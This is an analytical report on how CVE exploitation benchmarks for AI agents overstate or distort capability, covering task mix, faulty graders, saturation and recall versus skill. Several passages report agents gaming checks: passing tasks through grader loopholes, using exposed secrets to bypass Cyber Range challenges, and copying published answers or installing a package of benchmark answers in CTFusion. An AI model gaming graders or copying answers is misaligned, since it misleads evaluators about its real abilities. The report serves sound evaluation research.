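The same models do far better when someone has prepared the target. GPT-5.5 solved only one of the 30 firmware flaws in *ReproBench*, yet it built 120 full exploits in ExploitGym. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also solved one firmware flaw, but it triggered 13 of the 21 Windows kernel flaws when given a working virtual machine. The flaws and the information supplied also differed, so preparation may not explain the whole gap.

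The model rankings also suggest that the firmware test measures a separate ability. GLM-5.2 came first with five of the eight successes, while its predecessor, GLM-5.1, exploited only four of the 898 flaws in ExploitGym. The ReproBench researchers attribute GLM-5.2's lead mainly to its persistence in looking for firmware and its better fallback plans.

The low firmware scores are therefore good evidence that agents struggle to find firmware and run it in an emulator. Container benchmarks can't measure this weakness because their builders prepare every target. An attacker who owns a router, or can reach one over the internet, doesn't need to do either step, so the scores are poor evidence that agents can't attack devices. The weakness matters more to someone who wants an agent to develop attacks on hundreds of devices without buying them.

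The successes on browsers and kernels show that strong models aren't limited to easy bugs with published exploits, but documentation may still matter. In most of these experiments, the agent started with a patch or a crashing input, either of which reveals a great deal about the flaw. Researchers have also written extensively about how to attack Linux, and Pu and colleagues suggest this may be why their agents did about equally well in different parts of the kernel.

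There is the least evidence on firewalls and VPN gateways, which attackers often target. ReproBench includes a Zyxel firewall and many routers, but its results mostly reflect set-up. Firewalls and VPN gateways run proprietary software that probably has fewer public write-ups than Linux or Firefox, so an agent that can exploit Firefox may still struggle with a firewall.

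## How much does an easy mix raise the headline score?

An easy mix can raise a benchmark score by 20 points or more, but only if the agent does much better on easy tasks than on hard ones. Nobody can calculate the exact effect for CVE-Bench because it has no tasks in several important classes, but agents succeed far more often at some of its attack types than at others.

### The score as a weighted average

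A benchmark's score is the sum, over all classes of vulnerability, of each class's share of the tasks times the agent's success rate on that class:

score = (share of class 1 × success rate on class 1) + (share of class 2 × success rate on class 2) + …

The success rate in the target population follows the same formula, but with the population's shares.

Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of web bugs and 30% of other bugs. On a benchmark that is 80% web bugs, it scores 0.80 × 90% + 0.20 × 30% = 78%. In a population that is 45% web bugs, its success rate would be 0.45 × 90% + 0.55 × 30% = 57%. The benchmark score is 21 points too high for that population, even though both success rates were measured correctly.

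With two classes, the error equals the easy class's excess share times the gap between the success rates. Here, that is (0.80 − 0.45) × (90% − 30%) = 21 points. A skewed mix therefore makes little difference for an agent that fails at nearly everything, or for one that is about equally good at both classes. It matters most for agents that do well on the easy class and poorly on the hard one.

The mix can also reverse a ranking. A second agent that succeeded on 80% of web bugs and 60% of other bugs would score 76% on this benchmark, slightly below the first agent. Its success rate in the population would be 69%, well above the first agent's 57%.

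Reweighting the score to match the population's shares can make it imprecise. If the benchmark had 40 tasks, only eight would be non-web bugs, and those eight would carry 55% of the weight in the corrected score. The margin of error would be about 10 points either way for the raw score of 78% and about 18 points for the corrected 57%.

Reweighting also assumes that a benchmark's web bugs are as hard as web bugs in general. They may well be easier, since the filters that select simple, well-documented bugs also apply within each class. If the agent's true success rate on all web bugs were 75% rather than 90%, its rate in the population would be 50%, but reweighting would still give 57%.

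### Classes with no tasks

Reweighting needs a success rate for each class, so it can't estimate the true rate when the benchmark leaves some classes out, but we can still calculate limits on that rate. Suppose a benchmark is a fair sample of 40% of the population, and agents score 78% on it. That part contributes 0.40 × 78% = 31 percentage points to the true rate. The untested 60% could contribute anything from 0 to 60 points, so the true rate lies between 31% and 91%.

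The range is as wide as the untested share, so adding more tasks of the same kind won't narrow it. Adding tasks from the missing classes would narrow it, as would making an assumption about those classes. If agents do no better on the untested classes than on the tested ones, the upper limit falls to 78%. That assumption is plausible for kernel flaws but less certain for firewalls, where a missing authentication check in the administration page might be very easy to exploit once someone has the device running.

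### CVE-Bench's scores since 2025

The top score on CVE-Bench rose from 13% to 90% in about a year, but the published results come from quite different tests. The first ones, from Zhu and colleagues, used OpenAI's GPT-4o in three agent systems. With five attempts per task, the best results were 13% in the zero-day setting and 25% in the one-day setting. (The paper's introduction gives 13% as a one-day result, but its results section and conclusion both give it as zero-day.)

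*AXE* (Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) also used GPT-4o, but gave its system the bug class, the location of the faulty code and access to the program's source. The system solved 30% of the tasks within five attempts, compared with 10% when it had none of this information.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) gives 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 87% for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. VentureBeat reported that the model before those, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, was a close second to GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI found that GPT-5.4 Thinking did worse than GPT-5.3-Codex, and its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.5's result as slightly higher than previous ones.

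The table adds *CyberEvolver*'s results for Kimi-K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model. The model ran both in a basic agent and in a system that rewrites the agent's instructions and tools after each failure.

| Model and agent | Help given | Attempts | Tasks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, best of three agents | None | 5 | 40 | 13% |
| GPT-4o, best of three agents | CVE description | 5 | 40 | 25% |
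| GPT-4o, AXE | Bug class, code location, source code | 5 | 40 | 30% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | None | 1 | 34 | 87% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | None | 1 | 34 | 90% |
| Kimi-K2.5, basic agent | None | 1 | 40 | 18% |
| Kimi-K2.5, CyberEvolver | None | Up to 16 | 40 | 37.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5, CyberEvolver | CVE description | Up to 16 | 40 | 45% |

OpenAI's test was stricter than the original in allowing only one attempt per task (it averaged the results of three runs), but more generous in other ways. The GPT-4o agents had to stop after 30 rounds, while GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could fill up to ten context windows, each holding the most text the model can handle at once. OpenAI attributes much of that model's improvement to the additional context windows, because finding flaws involves trying many commands in "an almost brute-force approach".

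OpenAI also left out six tasks that it had trouble setting up. GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored about 77% if it had failed all six and about 92% if it had solved them all.

The gap between Kimi-K2.5 and OpenAI's models is harder to interpret. *CyberEvolver* used version 2.1 of the benchmark, which is graded more strictly than the version 1.0 OpenAI used. The agents also differed, which matters a lot: Kimi-K2.5 scored 35% in the zero-day setting with four attempts when it ran in T-Agent, one of the three systems Zhu and colleagues had tested. Sajadi and colleagues put T-Agent's score with GPT-4o at 10%, so newer models seem much better at these tasks, even under stricter grading.

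#### How precise is a score on 40 tasks?

The original 13% was five successes in 40 tasks, which is compatible with a true success rate of about 5% to 26% on CVEs of the same kind. The range for 90% on 34 tasks is about 76% to 96%. The improvement from 13% to 90% is far too large to be chance, but the difference between 87% and 90% is only about three runs out of 102.

Even these ranges are probably too narrow, because some of the tasks are closely related. The three LoLLMs tasks originally used the same version of the program, and Zhu, Kellermann and Kang report in *CVE-Bench v2.0* that they changed the tasks so that an agent couldn't solve all three at once.

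Running the same tasks more often doesn't help much. Kimi-K2.5's basic agent solved 18.3% of the zero-day tasks on an average attempt, and only 20% at least once in 16 attempts. It solved the same few tasks on nearly every attempt and almost never solved the rest, so its score depends heavily on which tasks the builders included.

Other small test sets have the same problem. OpenAI reports that the AI Security Institute scored GPT-5.5 at 90.5% (±12.9 points) on its expert-level tasks and GPT-5.4 at 71.4% (±19.8 points). The ranges overlap despite the 19-point difference between the scores.

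### What the early successes consisted of

Many of the early successes came from one type of attack and one tool. T-Agent's supervisor assigns work to specialist agents, and Zhu and colleagues gave its SQL specialists sqlmap, a program that automatically finds and exploits SQL injection. Reading data from the database accounted for 68% of T-Agent's successes in the zero-day setting and 30% in the one-day setting, but none of AutoGPT's.

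In one task, which involved a billing system, sqlmap found the injection point. The supervisor then told the specialists to write their own attack, and all 12 of their attempts failed. They went back to sqlmap, which extracted the data. The benchmark reasonably counts this as a success for the agent, since a real attacker could use the same tool. But the result gives little indication of how T-Agent would do on a flaw that no existing tool can exploit.

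Sqlmap wasn't enough by itself. A third system, Cy-Agent, tried it on most of the tasks and still had a much lower success rate than the other two. Not every scanner could find the flaws, either. OWASP ZAP, a standard web scanner, identified none of the 40, according to Sajadi and colleagues.

AutoGPT succeeded on the payroll system through an easier SQL injection than the listed one. If researchers sorted the results by listed bug class, they would credit some successes to flaws the agent did not exploit.

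### Success by type of attack

Few papers report success by bug class. Luo and colleagues do, but for repairing flaws rather than exploiting them. Across ten models and 190 CVEs, the repair success rate ranged from 10.8% for code injection to 46.6% for operating-system command injection. The rate for cross-site scripting, which is usually simple to exploit, was 25.1%. A flaw that is easy to exploit may still be hard to fix, so these rates shouldn't go into the formula for an exploitation benchmark.

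We can calculate exploitation rates by matching CVE-Bench's reference attacks to the CVEs that Sajadi and colleagues list as solved. The table shows how many tasks AXE solved within five attempts, first with no help and then with the bug class, code location and source code.

| Reference attack | Tasks | Solved without help | Solved with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read data from the database | 9 | 3 | 5 |
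| Create a file on the server | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Make the service stop responding | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Raise a user's privileges | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Make the server send a forbidden request | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Read files on the server | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Change the database | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Log in as administrator | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With help, AXE solved 9 of the 13 tasks that involve reading the database or sending a forbidden request (69%), but only 3 of the other 27 (11%). Those two types make up about a third of CVE-Bench. At the same success rates, the score would have been 40% instead of 30% if they had made up half of the benchmark, and 17% if they had made up a tenth. Picking the two best types after seeing the results exaggerates the contrast, and type of attack is only a rough guide to bug class. Even so, the mix clearly matters, even in a benchmark made up entirely of critical web flaws.

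The success rate for a class also depends on how much information the agent is given. AXE solved none of the four forbidden-request tasks without help and all four with it. Reweighting a zero-day score therefore requires success rates from the zero-day setting, because rates from tests that provide more information could give a very different result.

Most of AXE's failures had little to do with writing the attack itself. Sajadi and colleagues examined 25 of them, some with several causes, and found that AXE got the details of the attack wrong in only six. More often, it misunderstood what the flaw allowed (15 cases), aimed at the wrong part of the program (11), or missed a precondition, such as logging in first (11). One LoLLMs flaw, for instance, works only after the attacker changes a setting, but AXE kept repeating the final step.

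Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern when agents tried to reproduce 80 web CVEs. The agents handled simple library flaws well but consistently failed on services with several components that required a login. It may therefore be better to classify tasks by their number of steps and preconditions than by whether they involve the web.

#### A rough estimate for a wider population

ExploitGym gives some idea of how much the score might fall if CVE-Bench included harder targets. GPT-5.5 scores at least about 90% on CVE-Bench but only 25.95% on ExploitGym, according to Neowin. On an even mix of the two kinds of task, its success rate would be about 58%, or 32 points below its CVE-Bench score. The rate would be about 52% if its ExploitGym score were the 13.4% it got under the original protocol.

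These figures only roughly indicate the size of the effect. The even split is arbitrary, and some ExploitGym tasks may be impossible, which would make the true gap smaller. But ExploitGym gives agents an input that triggers the flaw, while OpenAI's CVE-Bench test gives them no description, so the gap could be larger under equal conditions.

### Mistakes in grading

Faulty grading can also raise a score, but it is a separate problem from a skewed mix. A faulty grader gives credit for attacks that never happened, so the success rates in the formula are too high, and reweighting can't fix them. When only the mix is skewed, the agent did carry out the attacks, but the benchmark contains too many of one kind.

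Version 2.0 of CVE-Bench corrected two faults of this kind. One goal is to make the web application send a request to a server it shouldn't contact, and the original grader checked only whether that server had received a request. In trials, a GPT-4o agent kept passing a fairly complex task by contacting the server directly. The new grader accepts requests only from the web application.

The other fault was in a check that searched the database logs for a "sleep" command. An agent could pass by placing the command in a part of a query that the database never ran. The agent now has to extract data from a particular column.

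Zhu and colleagues report that the first fix lowered agents' success rates by up to 10% and the second by up to 32.5%. The fixes affect only three and nine of the 40 tasks respectively (7.5% and 22.5%), so the reported drops can't be percentage points on the whole benchmark. They are probably relative reductions, or reductions on a subset of the tasks.

The revision also corrected two tasks that had counted a failed login as a success. It closed a loophole in the payroll system that let attackers open the administrator's page without logging in.

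OpenAI was still using version 1.0 in April 2026, so some of the successes behind its high scores may be false. Its models do take unintended routes when they find them. In two scenarios in Cyber Range, OpenAI's set of simulated networks, GPT-5.3-Codex used secrets exposed by a logging service to bypass the intended challenge. But a model that can carry out the real attack has less need for a shortcut, so the fixes might lower its score less than GPT-4o's.

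The easy task mix and the faulty grading may have compounded each other. CVE-Bench has nine tasks whose reference attack reads the database, and the faulty "sleep" check also affected nine tasks. If these are the same nine, T-Agent did best on tasks that were also among the most leniently graded.

### When most of the tasks are solved

A benchmark is close to saturation when the best models solve nearly all of it, which leaves little room to tell them apart.

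The earlier agent succeeds on 90% of web bugs and 30% of others, while a hypothetical new agent succeeds on 95% and 70%. On a benchmark with only web bugs, they would score 90% and 95%, a difference of two tasks in 40. In the population that is 45% web bugs, their success rates would be 57% and 81%.

OpenAI's results follow this pattern. GPT-5.3-Codex was only 3 points ahead of GPT-5.2-Codex on CVE-Bench, but it solved 12 of the 15 Cyber Range scenarios, compared with 8 for the older model. GPT-5.5 was only slightly better than its predecessors on CVE-Bench, but it solved 14 Cyber Range scenarios, compared with 11 for GPT-5.4. On CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long attacks with many stages, GPT-5.5's average success rate was 26%, compared with 9% for GPT-5.4.

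A high score on an easy set is still useful for some purposes. OpenAI's security experts consider the flaws in CVE-Bench "relatively straightforward", and the company uses the benchmark to measure how consistently a model can exploit them. Consistency matters because an attacker who often fails at simple attacks is more likely to attract attention. OpenAI acknowledges that web flaws are less operationally relevant than system or kernel flaws, and it treats a high score as necessary but not sufficient for its "High" rating of cyber capability.

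Models' scores on CVE-Bench are now very close, even when it is used as a test of consistency. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.2-Codex's result missed its threshold for that rating and that GPT-5.3-Codex's met it. The threshold must therefore lie between 87% and 90%, a difference of about three runs. OpenAI did not rely on this test alone, and it describes the rating of GPT-5.3-Codex as a precaution.

A test can also be too hard to separate models. Neither GPT-5.2-Codex nor GPT-5.3-Codex solved a single CyScenarioBench challenge, so in February 2026 that test couldn't show which was better. It became more useful as models improved, and Irregular reports an average success rate of 59% for GPT-6 Astra. ExploitBench, like CVE-Bench, has become too easy. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it, so a later model can't score higher.

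## Can recall of a published exploit be told apart from skill on an easy bug?

Researchers can partly separate recall from skill, but most exploitation benchmarks don't include the tests needed to do it. The best evidence suggests that agents can exploit some easy bugs whose exploits they have never seen. It is still unknown how much recall adds to the high scores on older web bugs, such as those in CVE-Bench.

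### The 2024 dispute

In April 2024, Fang and colleagues reported that an agent using GPT-4, given five attempts per flaw, exploited 13 of 15 flaws (87%) with the CVE description but only one (7%) without it. With the description, its average success rate on a single attempt was 40%. GPT-3.5 and eight open-source models exploited none of the flaws.

The security researcher Chris Rohlf (2024), in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, replied that the result didn't show an ability to write exploits. He found public exploits for 11 of the flaws, all very simple and linked from the NVD entries. Since the agent could search the web, he thought it was probably finding and running these exploits. When he gave GPT-4 only a CVE description, it failed because it lacked a detail that the public exploits include but the description leaves out.

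Fang and colleagues' paper already contained a reasonable answer to the charge of recall. Eleven of the 15 flaws became public after GPT-4's training cutoff of 6 November 2023, and the agent exploited nine of those 11 (82%). This doesn't answer Rohlf's charge of retrieval, because the agent could have looked up exploits for the newer flaws. Only three of the four older flaws have a CVE number, so at least eight of the exploits Rohlf found must be for the newer ones.

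Even as a test of recall, the comparison is weak evidence. The agent succeeded on all four older flaws, as one would expect if it remembered them, and both of its failures were on newer ones. But if the two failures were spread at random over the 15 flaws, both would be among the 11 newer ones 52% of the time (11/15 × 10/14). The groups also differ in more than age, since all four older flaws and none of the newer ones are in WordPress plugins.

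Some details of the experiment count against Rohlf's explanation. The weaker models ran in the same agent framework and still scored zero, so making use of a public exploit must take some ability. GPT-4 itself failed on HertzBeat, although Rohlf found it easy to extract an exploit from the advisory. (Fang and colleagues suspect that the advisory's Chinese text confused the agent.)

The agent's logs might have resolved the dispute by showing which pages it opened, but Fang and colleagues published neither the logs nor the code. They also withheld the prompt at OpenAI's request.

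### Comparing CVEs from before and after the cutoff

A model can't recall an exploit published after its training data ends, so recall may be why it does better on older CVEs. But the mix of bugs may have changed between the two periods, which can create a gap in success rates without recall or hide one that recall caused. The table gives an invented example of each.

| Example | Share of web bugs | Success on web bugs | Success on other bugs | Overall success |
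|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recall, older CVEs | 80% | 90% | 30% | 78% |
| No recall, newer CVEs | 50% | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Recall, older CVEs | 50% | 95% | 45% | 70% |
| Recall, newer CVEs | 80% | 80% | 30% | 70% |

In the example without recall, the agent is equally good at old and new bugs of each type, but its overall success rate falls by 18 points because web bugs become less common. In the example with recall, the agent does 15 points better on older bugs of both types, but the growing share of web bugs completely hides this difference in the overall rate. Comparing old and new bugs of the same type would give the right answer in both examples, as long as bugs of that type haven't become easier or harder.

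The Linux kernel experiment by Pu and colleagues is the most careful comparison of this kind. They dated each flaw by its patch, which is usually public before the CVE record, and checked that the older and newer flaws had a similar mix of types. Race conditions made up 24.1% of the older flaws and 23.8% of the newer ones, and the shares of out-of-bounds errors were also close. The stronger model scored 6 points higher on the older flaws than on the newer ones, and the weaker model scored 3 points higher.

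With only 100 flaws, that result doesn't rule out a large effect from recall. The stronger model's 6-point gap is compatible with a true gap anywhere from 26 points in favour of the older flaws to 14 points in favour of the newer ones. If recall raised the success rate from 45% to 60%, a study would need about 170 flaws on each side of the cutoff to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

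Few benchmarks have that many recent flaws. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) introduces KEX-bench, which tests whether agents can build the components of a kernel attack. Only three of its CVEs postdate the models' cutoffs, so the researchers were right not to calculate a before-and-after rate.

Other researchers have drawn stronger conclusions from equally small numbers. *EvoPoC* (2026) describes a system that uses GPT-5 and a store of attack knowledge to write exploits for financial programs on blockchains. The paper concludes that the system's success on four cases from after the cutoff rules out memorization. The system didn't need recall for those four, but its success on them is weak evidence about the older cases. Better evidence against memorization is that GPT-5 without the knowledge store produced no working exploit in any of 88 cases. If it had memorized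 the attacks, it should have reproduced at least a few.

#### How reliable are the dates?

A model's cutoff can be uncertain. *EvoPoC* puts GPT-5's cutoff at May 2024, whereas *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) puts it at September 2024. A CVE from July 2024 would count as new only under the May date.

Developers often publish a fix, or discuss a bug report in public, weeks or months before the CVE record is published. Ullah and colleagues write that their 841 CVEs had "zero prior exposure" in training, because the CVEs date from June 2024 onwards and the models' stated cutoff was May 2024. The training data could still include fixes for some of the earliest CVEs in the set. Sajadi and colleagues left a safer margin when they tested AXE on CVE-Bench with GPT-4o, whose stated cutoff of 1 October 2023 is seven months before the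 first CVE in the benchmark.

CVE-Bench probably has no flaws published after the newer models' cutoffs, so it can't be used to compare their scores on flaws from before and after. All 40 of its CVEs were public by 14 June 2024, and Pu and colleagues give 30 September 2024 as the cutoff for GPT-5.1 Codex. The later OpenAI models that scored 87% and 90% presumably have cutoffs at least as late.

### Switching off search

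Retrieval is easier to test than recall because researchers can run the same agent with and without internet access. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) made this comparison using puzzles from capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into deliberately vulnerable programs to find a hidden string. Adding web search raised an agent's success rate from 12.59% to 24.07%.

The logs contained 71 cases of cheating. In 63, the agent copied the answer from a website or other outside source, and in the other eight it followed a published solution. In one case, the agent installed a software package that contained the answers to the whole benchmark. The two success rates correspond to 68 and 130 solutions out of 540 (180 puzzles for each of three models). That gain of 62 solutions is smaller than the number of cheating cases, so cheating could account for all of it.

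A CVE benchmark is harder to cheat on than a puzzle with a fixed answer, because the agent needs an attack that works on the running target. But an agent can still look up a published answer. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent that had to repair a flaw in an open-source package. After reading the bug description, the agent made four web requests in a row, and the last one fetched the official fix.

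Removing the search tool doesn't fully prevent an agent from looking up a published exploit. The agent can also download pages from the command line, so the benchmark has to block the agent's internet connection.

If an agent scores lower offline, copied exploits may explain only part of the drop, because agents also use the internet to read manuals and look up general techniques, as human attackers do. Even if the score doesn't drop, the model may still be recalling exploits from training.

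Researchers can't switch off a model's memory in the same way. Lee and colleagues told the agent not to use prior knowledge of the puzzles, and its solutions fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. They attribute the drop to contamination, but it could be chance. A model also probably can't distinguish a remembered solution from general knowledge, so the instruction may have made the agent discard useful ideas too.

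#### PenForge and AXE

Two results on CVE-Bench show that a score is hard to interpret when the agent may have had access to published exploits. *PenForge* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that explores a website, ranks the likely types of attack and creates a specialist agent for each one it tries. The system solved 12 of the 40 tasks (30%) in the zero-day setting with five attempts per task. AXE solved 10% when it had no information about the flaw.

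Sajadi and colleagues, who built AXE, criticise the PenForge evaluation because the model's training cutoff falls after the CVEs became public, the system could retrieve information from the internet, and Huang and colleagues didn't release full logs. PenForge uses Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose cutoff Ullah and colleagues list as November 2024. It also queries Perplexity, an online AI search service, for background on vulnerabilities and attack strategies. AXE used GPT-4o and had no internet access.

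The criticism is fair, but the 20-point gap doesn't measure recall or retrieval. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a more capable model than GPT-4o, and the two systems are organised differently, so PenForge might have scored higher even on flaws that nobody had written about. Running PenForge offline would have shown how much retrieval contributed, and testing it on CVEs from after November 2024 would have given some idea of how much recall contributed.

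PenForge sometimes reached a different goal from the reference attack. For one flaw, the reference attack reads the database, but PenForge logged in as the administrator. That makes it less likely that PenForge copied the reference attack, although another public write-up could have described PenForge's route. PenForge also failed on 28 tasks, so the chance to recall or retrieve an exploit was far from a guarantee of success.

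### Withholding the description or the patch

Researchers can also give the agent less information about the flaw. If it still succeeds, and the exploit can't have been in its training data, that is good evidence of skill.

A failure is harder to interpret. When Fang and colleagues removed the CVE description, their agent's success rate fell from 87% to 7%. The description had identified the flaw to attack, but it had also given the agent something to search for, so the drop is consistent with either skill or recall. Missing information can also lower success rates for reasons unrelated to published exploits. Liu and colleagues found that agents' success at reproducing web flaws fell by more than a third when they had incomplete login details.

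The CVE-GENIE experiment that removed advisories and patches is close to the test Rohlf asked for. The system reproduced nine of the 15 CVEs using only the description and the program's source code. All 15 CVEs came out after January 2025, at least eight months after the models' stated cutoff. That margin is much safer than in the main experiment, although an early fix or bug report could still have been in the training data. The nine successes are some of the best evidence that agents can exploit easy bugs without having seen the exploit.

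However, all 15 CVEs were easy for the system, and nine successes are compatible with a true success rate of about 32% to 84% on similar CVEs. The size of the drop is also uncertain, because the starting score of 15 out of 15 is a result of the selection. Some of the CVEs might have failed if rerun even with nothing removed.

When CVE-GENIE had only the description of the crash in the SQL parsing library, it failed in one run and succeeded in the next, using a different input from the one in the published PoC. This suggests that it worked out the attack itself. But the CVE dates from 2024, so the cutoff does less to rule out recall.

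#### Recall and missing information

An agent that remembers an exploit should need a description less. If agents rely on recall, withholding the description should therefore reduce their performance less on older CVEs than on newer ones.

Fang and colleagues' results are weak evidence that GPT-4 had not memorized the older flaws. Without the CVE description, it identified the right flaw in five of the 15 cases, though it exploited only one. They report that it found 55.6% of the flaws from after the cutoff. No whole number out of 11 gives that percentage, but five out of nine does, which would mean that all five were newer flaws. If GPT-4 had memorized the older flaws, it should have identified at least some of them.

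#### Supplying the exploit instead

Giving agents a PoC helps show how much recall could matter. In KEX-bench, agents succeeded in 37 of 495 runs (7.5%) with only a description and patch, and in 113 of 495 (22.8%) when they also had a PoC. An agent that remembered the PoC perfectly would do no better than one that was given it, so recall of these PoCs could add at most about 15 percentage points to the success rate. Remembering a complete exploit might add more, but the benchmark changes the values an attack must target each time the system restarts. In six tests, the checker rejected every attempt to reuse an earlier result.

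Simple web bugs rarely have this protection. A request that works on one copy of a website will usually work on another, so an agent that remembers it may need to do little else. Recall can probably help much more with these bugs than with kernel flaws.

### Altering the program

Another approach is to change the code without changing what it does, for example by renaming functions or rewriting loops. The flaw remains, but the code no longer matches anything in the training data, so a model that relied on memory should do worse on the altered version.

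*RustMizan* (2026) applies this test to 42 memory-safety CVEs in programs written in Rust. The task is to find flaws, not exploit them. To check that the test works, the researchers trained some open-source models on the benchmark. As expected, these models did much better on the original code and then much worse on the altered code.

Four leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, showed no overall sign of memorization, although one of them named CVE numbers from memory. But the models were right only 56% to 65% of the time about whether a piece of code was vulnerable, and guessing would be right about half the time, so their scores had little room to drop.

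When scores do fall, the altered code may simply be harder to understand. *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) reports that the average success rate fell from 32.8% to 20.4% after changes modelled on ordinary software development. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 63.3% to 36.8% after these changes, but only to 49.7% after artificial ones such as renaming, which removes some of the most obvious cues for memory. The larger drop after ordinary development changes suggests that much of it came from confusion, though extensive changes could also interfere more with recall.

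Measuring how familiar a model is with the code can help separate the two explanations. *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) measured how predictable three open-weight models found the original code in bug-fixing tasks. When the code was altered, the models' performance tended to drop more on code they had found more predictable, which confusion alone wouldn't obviously cause. However, the correlations were only small to medium, and the method requires access to the model's internal probabilities, which companies often don't provide for their best models.

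*AgentXploit* applies a version of this test to exploitation by removing names, comments and file paths from the code. It doesn't claim that its results are free of contamination, because the model may still remember general attack patterns.

#### Does remembering a technique count as recall?

Remembering a general technique is different from remembering a particular exploit, because a technique also works on new bugs, and most people would count applying it as skill. In *ExploitBench*, agents drew on known techniques, much as human experts do, but the researchers didn't see them reproduce published exploits word for word.

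Recall and skill are hard to separate on easy web bugs because the exploit is mostly standard technique. A typical SQL injection exploit contains a familiar kind of malicious input and the location of the vulnerable page and field. If an agent can already use the technique, recalling the exploit would add only the location. The location can still matter a great deal, since AXE often targeted the wrong part of the program even with the faulty code identified.

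The balance between recall and skill may vary by bug class. Chen and colleagues suggest that memorized patterns help more with path traversal, while remote code execution requires longer chains of reasoning. They offer this as an interpretation of their results and didn't test it directly.

#### Comparing the attack with the published one

A close match between an agent's attack and a published exploit can also be a sign of copying. Wang and colleagues use a second agent to look for such copying in ExploitGym. The check makes sense for browser and kernel exploits, which are long enough for two people to write very differently. It is much less useful for a short web attack, since anyone who understood the bug might send almost the same request. *PatchBench* (2026) raises a similar concern that models can produce patches very similar to the historical ones without working out the cause of the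 flaw. The paper doesn't claim to identify what a model memorized, since companies don't disclose their training data.

The number of attempts is also only a rough guide. Success on the first attempt doesn't prove recall. In Pu and colleagues' kernel experiment, the stronger model succeeded with its first PoC in six cases, but three of those flaws had patches from after the cutoff. A long log doesn't rule out recall either, because an agent that knows the exploit may still have trouble using the website. One of the WordPress attacks in Fang and colleagues' study took 100 steps, 70 of them spent navigating the site. *CyberEvolver* concluded from a review of its agents' logs that memorized answers were unlikely to explain the gains, but it couldn't rule out earlier exposure to public write-ups.

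### Comparing CVEs with and without a public exploit

If recall matters, agents should do better on CVEs that have a public exploit. Because easy bugs attract more exploits, the comparison has to be between bugs of similar difficulty. Matching by bug class only partly controls for difficulty, because some SQL injections are much easier than others, and the easier ones may be more likely to have a public exploit.

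CVE-GENIE's results can't separate recall from skill, even when CVEs are compared within the same bug class. In that comparison, the system did about 14 points better on CVEs with a proof of concept (PoC). But it received the PoC as part of its input, and the CVEs were newer than the models' stated cutoff, so the gap mostly reflects the help of having a PoC to read, along with any remaining difference in difficulty.

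A stronger test would combine this comparison with the training cutoff. Suppose an offline agent given no PoCs has the following success rates on one class of bug.

| CVEs and exploits published | With a public exploit | Without | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cutoff | 80% | 55% | 25 points |
| After the cutoff | 65% | 55% | 10 points |

The agent can't have seen the newer exploits, so the 10-point gap after the cutoff must have another cause, such as people publishing exploits more often for easier bugs. If that cause was equally strong before the cutoff, it accounts for 10 points of the 25-point gap there, and recall accounts for the other 15.

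The calculation would be wrong if the link between a bug's ease of exploitation and the publication of an exploit had changed. It may have, because people now use AI to write many public exploits, which may make exploits for harder bugs more common. Researchers would also need to date both the exploit and the CVE, because some exploits appear more than a year after the flaw becomes public.

The main obstacle is the number of CVEs required. A study would need about 310 CVEs in each of the four groups, or more than 1,200 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the 15-point effect in this example. CVE-Bench has 40, and CVE-GENIE reproduced 428. ARVO is large enough, but each of its flaws comes with a triggering input, so it has no group without a PoC.

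## How should a CVE benchmark be chosen and reported to limit the bias?

Benchmark builders should choose CVEs to suit the decision that the score will inform, then publish enough about each one for readers to correct for bias in the selection. Most of this reporting takes little work, but adding vulnerabilities that are hard to reproduce or that nobody has written about takes much more.

### Should a benchmark be representative at all?

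A benchmark that matches the mix of real CVEs isn't always the most useful. A web hosting company has good reason to test agents on WordPress plugins, which attackers often target, and would learn little from kernel flaws.

A benchmark meant to test whether a new model gives attackers a dangerous ability needs hard targets, even if they are rare. A representative sample would probably contain too few. If such a sample of 40 tasks included four kernel flaws, GPT-5.5 would have about a 62% chance of failing on all four, given that it exploited 11% of the kernel flaws in ExploitGym. Readers might then wrongly conclude that it can't attack kernels. Wang and colleagues included 193 kernel flaws, enough to separate the two strongest models clearly from the other five.

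Each purpose calls for a different way of choosing CVEs.

| Purpose | Which CVEs to use | Most useful result |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the threat from attackers' usual methods | Random sample of CVEs known to be exploited | Success rate for each type of target |
| Estimate how many new CVEs an agent could exploit | Random sample of all recent CVEs | Success rate, with limits that allow for CVEs nobody could rebuild |
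| Detect a dangerous new ability | Hardest targets that experts can find | Whether the agent ever succeeds, and at what cost |
| Measure reliability on simple attacks | Easy bugs | Success over many repeated attempts |
| Compare models over time | Fixed set, from easy to very hard | Success at each level of difficulty |
| Separate skill from recall | Similar bugs with and without public exploits, from before and after the training cutoff | Gaps between the groups |

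One benchmark can serve several of these purposes if its builders report the parts separately.

### Drawing the sample and counting the losses

To represent a population of CVEs, benchmark builders can list them, group them by bug class or type of software, and draw at random from each group. They can draw extra CVEs from a rare but important group if they reweight the score afterwards.

Some recent projects do part of this. *FORGE* used 603 CVEs selected for variety in bug class, programming language and project type. Luo and colleagues favoured the bug classes on MITRE's top-25 list but capped the number of CVEs from any one class or project. Their 190 tasks come from 153 repositories, which largely avoids clusters like the three LoLLMs flaws in CVE-Bench.

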